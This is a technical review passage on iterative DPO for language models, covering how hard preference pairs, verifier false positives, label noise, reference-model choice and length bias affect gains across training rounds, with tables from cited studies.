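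*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that DPO cannot make a good answer more probable if the data does not contain it. This is true of the loss's direct effect, but training on one answer also changes the probability of others. In experiments for *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a single update on one pair raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one. A pair of bad answers can therefore still be useful for training if the label correctly identifies the better one.

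Even when the policy finds a rare right answer, learning it requires a larger change to the policy than learning from an easier prompt. Rao and colleagues' PACE paper derives a lower bound on the KL divergence needed to raise a prompt's pass rate. Raising it from 50% to 90% requires a divergence of at least 0.37, while raising it from 1% to 90% requires at least 3.8. A larger change is more likely to affect other answers.

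### When the probabilities of both answers fall

When two answers are very similar, likelihood displacement often lowers the probability of both, according to *DPO-Shift*. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces part of the problem to the logarithms in the loss. Suppose both answers start at 1% probability. Cutting the rejected answer to 0.1% reduces the loss as much as raising the chosen answer to 10%, although the first change moves only a tenth as much probability. DPO can therefore reduce its loss by suppressing the rejected answer without making the chosen one more likely.

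If a chosen answer becomes less probable during training, more training on the same pairs may not reverse the drop. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it through the next three. The figure was 4.21% with a modified loss that restrains the policy more strongly when a chosen answer loses probability.

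It is less clear that this explains the harm from hard chat pairs. Pang and colleagues tried several existing remedies on Llama-3-8B, and all of them lowered the length-controlled win rate from the 9.4% reached with plain DPO. Removing the tenth of pairs most likely to cause the problem gave 8.1%, and removing half gave 6.2%. Adding a term that favours a higher probability for the chosen answer, which had worked well in mathematics, gave 4.3%. They also found that answers with similar quality ratings tended to have less similar text, at least according to one embedding model.

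Very similar answers can still be useful if the difference between them is the error that training should correct. PACE pairs a failed solution with a repaired one, and these pairs have an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. When Rao and colleagues replaced the rejected answers with random wrong ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy fell from 22.2% to 19.8%.

### Wrong labels accumulate on hard prompts

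A verifier that rarely makes mistakes can still supply many wrong chosen answers if the prompts are hard. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a share $\varepsilon$ of the wrong ones. If the true pass rate is $p$, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon}$$

The table shows what happens when the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers.

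| True pass rate | Right answers accepted per 1,000 samples | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 samples | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 66% |
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 100% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. Its errors matter more on hard prompts because there are fewer right answers to outnumber them.

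Restricting a round to the solvable range still lets some wrong answers through. In the earlier pool, the policy can never solve 200 of the problems and solves the other 300 10% of the time. With eight samples per problem, the verifier would accept at least one answer to about 30 of the impossible problems and 190 of the hard ones. About 27% of the chosen answers would be wrong. The impossible problems would also look like the hardest ones in the solvable range, so a rule that favours difficulty would select them first.

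Developers could require at least two accepted answers per problem. That would leave only about two of the impossible problems, but it would also cut the hard ones from 190 to 73.

Rao and colleagues designed PACE partly to avoid these wrongly accepted answers, or false positives. Human experts checked a sample of accepted answers and found that 28% were wrong on problems that needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Even the lowest of these rates is much higher than in the 2% example. Language models used as judges found far fewer errors, at most 24.4% in the hardest group.

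If false positives were the main problem, drawing more samples per prompt should make the trained model worse. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for PACE and for ordinary iterative DPO with 2 to 16 samples.

| Model | Before | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
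| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

More samples lowered accuracy only on Llama, by about one point. When Rao and colleagues limited every Llama run to 5,000 pairs, accuracy stayed between 21.3% and 21.4% regardless of the number of samples, and was 21.9% with PACE. Extra false positives therefore seem to do little harm under normal conditions. The stronger argument for PACE is its speed. With Qwen3-4B, it took about a fifth as long per problem as sampling 16 answers.

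Rao and colleagues then deliberately replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and trained Llama for four rounds. The last column shows how often each method found an answer that matched a false label.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Matches with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 samples | 20.0 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 12.7 | 4.3% |
| 16 samples | 19.5 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19.1 | 28.1% |
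| PACE | 18.3 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.4 | 4.9% |

PACE finished highest and was the only method that improved in every round. The two-sample run matched the fewest false labels but did worst, falling well below the model's starting accuracy. Rao and colleagues attribute this to too little training data, but that run lost 11.8% of its pairs when they corrupted the labels, while PACE lost 13.7% and kept improving. The drop in accuracy must have another cause, so these results do not show that false positives determine how well a method performs with bad labels.

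### Hard pairs may need a different loss

Hard pairs can be used for SFT instead of being left out. Pang and colleagues agree that they are a poor fit for DPO. When they trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, performance fell as the gap between the two answers' quality ratings narrowed. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only for pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5. It then trains the model with SFT on the chosen answers from the remaining 7,387 pairs, which avoids contrasting two answers of similar quality.

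MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 5.1% to 7.7% for Mistral-7B. When Pang and colleagues used DPO for the hardest tenth of the pairs and SFT for the next hardest tenth, Llama's win rate fell to 8.7%, which suggests that matching the loss to the pairs' difficulty matters.

MixDPO is sensitive to its settings. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, below plain DPO. With Llama, MixDPO also scored lower than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, at 16.6% against 20.4%.

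SFT on hard samples can also make a model much worse. When Rao and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PACE's repaired solutions, without rejected answers, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 17.9% to 11.0%. MixDPO may have avoided similar damage because it uses SFT only as a short final stage after DPO.

Discarding hard pairs may also make a model less truthful. Pang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 46.0% on TruthfulQA with Selective DPO, which discards them, compared with 53.1% with plain DPO and 52.1% with MixDPO. The other model, Llama-3-8B, scored about the same with Selective DPO (53.9%) as with plain DPO (53.5%).

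### Evidence that some hard chat pairs help

Qi and colleagues trained a Tulu 3 model on the hardest 10% of chat pairs from each of four datasets, measuring difficulty by another model's implicit margins. The hardest pairs beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate. They also matched or beat the full set on every dataset, though the difference on UltraFeedback was within 0.03 points.

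The apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues may come from how the two studies measure difficulty. Gao and colleagues use models of the same kind as the one they train, while Qi and colleagues use a separate model that has already been through iterative DPO. A pair that is difficult for that model may not be difficult for Tulu. Qi and colleagues also report beating a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but their description of it does not mention validation loss, and they gave it only 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend at least 50%.

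Pairs of intermediate difficulty may be the most useful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated each pair's influence by measuring how closely its gradient aligned with the average gradient on 3,000 validation pairs. They divided 5,000 training pairs into three groups by influence and continued training two small models on each group:

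- Pairs with low influence made the models rank test pairs worse.
- Pairs with high influence helped at first, but later improved the ranking of some test pairs at the expense of many others.
- Pairs with medium influence gave steady improvement.

Influence and difficulty are related but distinct. In the Llama model, pairs with a larger implicit margin tended to have more influence (a correlation of 0.67), so the low-influence group contained many pairs that the model ranked wrongly or with a margin close to zero.

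For larger models, Zhang and colleagues used an estimate that needed less compute and kept only the pairs that scored in the middle range. Trained on this 64% of the pairs, Llama-3.1-8B beat its SFT version in 87.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 78.4% when trained on all the pairs. Training on only the discarded pairs still improved on the SFT model, with a win rate of 61.2%. The useful pairs also varied between models, which is a reason to reselect them as the policy changes.

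### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The studies differ in task, labels and number of rounds as well as in their findings.

| Study | Task | Source of labels | Prompts with no right answer | Rounds | Effect of hard samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAI-DPO | Mathematics | Verifier | Removed | 8 | Helped when combined with weak topics |
| PACE | Mathematics | Verifier | Repaired where possible | 4 | Hard negatives beat random ones |
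| Gao and colleagues | Chat | Ratings from language models | Not identified | 1 | Lowered win rates |
| Xiao and colleagues | Chat | Reward model | Not identified | 1 | Smaller gains than from easier prompts |
| Pang and colleagues | Chat | Ratings from language models | Not identified | 1 | Harmful with DPO, useful with SFT |
| Qi and colleagues | Chat | People and automatic ratings | Not identified | 1 | Slightly better than random pairs |

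The studies conflict partly because they define "hard" differently. SAI-DPO leaves out problems that the policy never solves, whereas the hardest quarter of chat prompts can include some with no good answer. Even among solvable problems, SAI-DPO did worse when it kept only the hardest half of its new pairs. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with a limit beyond which extra difficulty stops helping.

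"Easy" also means different things in mathematics and chat. An easy mathematics problem is one that the policy almost always solves, so there is little left to learn and there are few wrong answers to use as rejected responses. An easy chat prompt is one whose answers receive a high average reward, but the best answer may still be much better than the worst. This could explain why the easiest prompts worked best for chat and worst for mathematics.

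None of these chat studies remeasured difficulty after training and then ran another round. As a model improves, it seems able to learn from harder samples. Larger Qwen models could use more of the hard pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned almost as much from hard prompts as from easier ones. So samples that harm a model in the first round of iterative DPO might help it in a later one, if their labels are correct.

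## Why do the gains shrink or reverse over repeated rounds?

Later rounds usually add less because the policy has already learned most of what it can from the available prompts. They can also make the policy worse, because errors in the labels, the reference model or the rule for choosing pairs carry over from one round to the next. In several of the studies below, performance under iterative DPO had levelled off or begun to decline by the third round.

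### The usual curve

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, splitting the UltraFeedback prompts between the rounds. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For the last column, they trained once on all the prompts, with answers from the starting model. Their own method, POWER-DL, changes the loss and, at every update, moves each pair's label a small step towards the policy's current preference, so a label that conflicts with that preference gradually loses influence.

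| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One-shot, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| SimPO | 33.4% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| POWER-DL | 33.4% | 41.4% | 43.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

DPO gained 6.6 points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. On a benchmark of 805 prompts, the last gain equals about two more wins. POWER-DL gained more in its third round than in its second, so gains don't always level off by the third round.

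With all three methods, one-shot training beat three rounds, so the rise from round to round may come from training on more prompts rather than from newer answers. The one-shot runs could make up to three passes over the data, which may have helped them. On Arena-Hard, though, DPO scored almost the same either way, with 38.8% after three rounds and 38.4% after one-shot training.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran up to six rounds. They trained models to reconstruct a short text from the internal activations it produces in a language model, so their results may not carry over to chat. They stopped when the validation score barely improved, and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score instead of the last one. For the three models below, that checkpoint came from the fourth round.

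The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well another model can answer questions about the original text given only the reconstruction. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats.

| Source of activations | Model trained | Score: SFT | Round 1 | Round 4 | Repetitive: SFT | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 | 0.6% | 16.3% | 28.4% |
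| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 | 1.5% | 10.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Same model | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 | 0.3% | 30.1% | 55.5% |

The scores kept rising while the text got worse. Validation selected a checkpoint at which more than half of the Mistral model's outputs were repetitive, presumably because the validation score measured only the information recovered. Repetition grew even though Zhao and colleagues never used a repetitive output as a chosen answer.

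### Why targeted rounds run out of pairs

Successful training also removes the prompts that targeted rounds depend on. With eight samples, a prompt with pass rate $p$ yields at least one right and one wrong answer with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. The table follows a prompt that starts with a pass rate of 10%, assuming, as in the earlier ideal example, that each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7.

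| Rounds completed | Pass rate | Gain in the last round (points) | Chance of a right–wrong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | | 57% |
| 1 | 23% | 13 | 88% |
| 2 | 45% | 22 | 99% |
| 3 | 69% | 24 | 95% |
| 4 | 86% | 17 | 70% |
| 5 | 94% | 8 | 38% |
| 6 | 98% | 4 | 16% |

The problem becomes more useful for two rounds, then leaves the solvable range. After six rounds, developers would need about 46 samples on average to find one wrong answer.

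Much harder problems may never enter the range of pass rates that yields useful pairs. At a pass rate of 0.1%, eight samples contain a right answer less than 1% of the time, so progress on these problems depends on what the policy learns from related ones. The pool gradually divides into problems the policy almost always solves and problems it almost never solves, and neither group supplies many pairs. The remaining pairs are also less reliable because verifier errors make up a larger share of them.

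IUPO's gains of 0.9 points in its second round and 0.4 in its third fit this pattern but could have other causes. Drawing more samples or raising the temperature can keep an existing pool of prompts useful for a while. After that, developers need new prompts near the limit of the policy's ability.

### Answers grow longer

Many reward models favour long answers, and repeated rounds can turn a mild bias into a strong one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a seven-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds, replacing the reference model each round. By the end, its answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition.

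Their remedy adds the difference in length to the margin in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(u + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.02 and applied the penalty from the second round. A pair then starts with a gradient weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter.

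| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One-shot DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

The penalty brought answers back to GPT-4's length and raised the length-controlled win rate by five points. Repeated rounds produced a large gain on AlpacaEval 2, but one-shot DPO beat both iterative versions on Arena-Hard.

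### Errors pass into the next reference

*TPMM-DPO* tests how label errors build up when each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, using Llama-3.2-3B and 12,000 dialogue examples. After each round, a reward model ranked new answers from the policy, and the researchers flipped a random share of the labels. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Labels flipped | Standard, round 1 | Standard, round 2 | Standard, round 3 | Merged reference, round 2 | Merged reference, round 3 |
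|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

Standard iterative DPO improved in all three rounds with clean labels, but peaked in the second when 10% of the labels were flipped. Random flips below 50% still leave the better answer favoured on average, so in theory they should slow progress, not reverse it. The policy may have been fitting individual wrong labels.

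The proposed remedy is to make the next reference model by merging the earlier policies, averaging their parameters with weights learned from the preference pairs. An extra loss term prevents all the weight from going to one model. At 10% noise, even a plain average prevented the drop and reached 63.7% in the third round, which supports the idea that the reference model was part of the problem. Merging helped little when half or more of the labels were wrong.

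Merging also added 6.9 points with clean labels, so it must do more than filter out noise. It may keep the policy closer to its starting point. In the ideal case, two rounds with a replaced reference double the exponent on the reward. If averaging parameters roughly averages log-probabilities, an equal mix of the starting model and the first-round policy would raise the exponent by only half. Developers could get a similar effect from a larger $\beta$ or from keeping the original reference, but the experiments include neither.

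### Noisy labels from the loop itself

A reward model's mistakes are not random flips, because the same model tends to make the same mistake in every round. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, therefore trained a second model to judge whether each pair's label is right. They run it ten times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and measure how much the predictions $p_t$ disagree:

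$$\text{uncertainty} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} H(p_t)$$

$H$ is entropy and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. If five of ten runs return 0.9 and the other five return 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.37. If all ten return 0.9, it is zero, and the pair is likely to be selected for training. But it is also zero if all ten return 0.5, which means the model rates both answers as equally likely to be better. The measure detects disagreement between runs, so it misses errors and ties that are consistent across runs.

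On Zephyr-7B, the method's win rate against the SFT model was 69.9% after one round, 71.5% after two and 70.2% after three. A single DPO run on all the pairs from the original data and the three rounds reached 70.4%. On mathematics, with Qwen2-7B and no check against the correct answers, GSM8K accuracy was 88.2% before the first round and stayed between 88.4% and 88.6% over the three rounds.

Filtering seemed to help. In a version that compares individual reasoning steps, first-round accuracy on GSM8K was 88.8% with the filter. Without it, accuracy was 87.1%, below that of the SFT model. Wang and colleagues also found that their filter let through only about 3% less noise than simply choosing the pair with the widest reward gap.

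The method also softens doubtful labels, but the published formula cannot be correct. It gives the reversed label a weight of $1/(P+1)$, where $P$ is the pair's selection probability. This weight is never below one half, so training would favour the rejected answer. The experiments presumably used a different formula.

### When the supervision is too weak for DPO

Filtering depends on most of the supervision being sound. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied what happens when it isn't. A small model wrote the SFT examples for a larger one, and a classifier built on the same small model compared the larger model's answers. The tasks were mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following.

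SFT worked fairly well, and the larger model outperformed the small model that had supervised it. Up to six further rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered performance. When Ye and colleagues replaced the classifier with an oracle with access to the correct answers, DPO improved the same SFT model.

One explanation for the failure is the choice of $\beta$. With a small $\beta$, the policy moves far enough to exploit the classifier's errors. With a large $\beta$, it stays too close to the SFT model to correct the mistakes it copied from the examples. In a four-round test on GSM8K, smaller values worked better with the oracle, but with the classifier only a narrow range of larger values gave any improvement.

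Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the SFT data:

1. Split the SFT examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Let each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the same weak judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace up to 15% of the examples with preferred new answers.
5. Train a new model from the original pre-trained model on the revised data.

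This allows large changes without carrying over the previous model's errors, and it beat DPO on all the tasks. The judge was still necessary, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced examples without any comparison.

They also ran two rounds with people, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two answers. This time DPO did improve the SFT model. With a small $\beta$ it improved quickly and then levelled off, while label refinement went further. People could still compare everyday answers fairly reliably in a minute, so this test was easier than the one with the small model. Targeted rounds without a verifier face the harder problem, because the prompts a policy fails on are often the ones that people and models find hardest to judge.

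### When a pairing rule removes the wrong thing

A round can also damage the model while meeting its target. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe such a case from November 2026 in *One Byte, One Token*. They had converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that writes one byte at a time, and 46% of its answers contained repeated passages. To correct this, they sampled the model's own answers and ran three rounds of DPO that paired clean answers with the most repetitive ones.

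The first round cut the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. The answers to those problems also became three times as long, even though nearly all the rejected training answers were longer than the chosen ones. Zhang and colleagues began the second round by fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct answers, and accuracy rose to 92.7%.

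After the third round, only 0.2% of samples were bad, but the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered, which left little opportunity for repetition. The median length of its reasoning was 28 characters, compared with 136 and 210 in the first two rounds.

Zhang and colleagues blame the pairing rule, which selected the shortest clean answer as the preferred one. The shortest answers usually contained no reasoning. They changed the rule so that the chosen answer's reasoning must be at least a quarter as long as the rejected answer's, and the two answers must be as close as possible in total length. They report no results with the new rule. The same risk applies whenever developers choose pairs by one defect, because DPO trains the model on every consistent difference between the two answers.

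### Does an unwanted trait keep growing?

Whether a trait grows depends on how it is scored and which model each round starts from. Suppose a judge gives answers with an unwanted trait 0.1 more reward, and $\beta$ is also 0.1. If each policy becomes the next round's starting point and reference, the share of such answers in theory rises from 1% to 3%, 7% and then 17% over three rounds. If each round restarts from the original model and uses it as the reference, the share rises to 3% in the first round and stays there.

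In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each round continued from the previous round's model, and answers kept getting longer, a trait the reward model favoured. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* restarted the model in each cycle, and neither trait it tested grew stronger. The two experiments involve different traits and data, so they do not prove that the starting point made the difference. Restarting also prevents wanted improvements from building up over repeated rounds.

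### What to check after each round

Razin and colleagues' route-finding model ranked preference pairs with high accuracy but could not produce a correct route. Developers therefore need to sample complete answers to prompts kept out of training, not just measure ranking accuracy.

Researchers also need to test skills that the rounds do not target. With the length penalty, Liu and colleagues' model scored 73.7% on GSM8K after the first round, 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third, while the average reward of its answers kept rising. Zhao and colleagues tested their Llama model on summaries of patients' notes, a kind of text it had not seen in training. After four rounds, the share of reconstructions that gave the patient's sex correctly had fallen from 96% to 70%, which is no better than guessing without any text.

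The reasoning and the final answer need separate length measurements, because the average total length could stay the same while the reasoning disappears and the answer fills with repetition. The share of outputs that repeat themselves or reach the length limit is also worth recording.

A stopping rule is most useful if developers set it before the first round. They could stop when the gain on the target is too small to distinguish from chance or another measure falls below a fixed limit, then return to the last checkpoint that passed. If two checkpoints differ on 10% of 1,000 test problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one point, so a gain of less than two points is weak evidence of progress. Choosing the best of several rounds also inflates its score on the test used to choose it, so the final result should come from a separate set of prompts.

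How many rounds are worth running depends on what the model is for. Liu and colleagues' model gained 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 7.3 on GSM8K between the first and second rounds. A developer might accept that trade-off for a general chat assistant, but should go back to the first-round model for a mathematics tutor.
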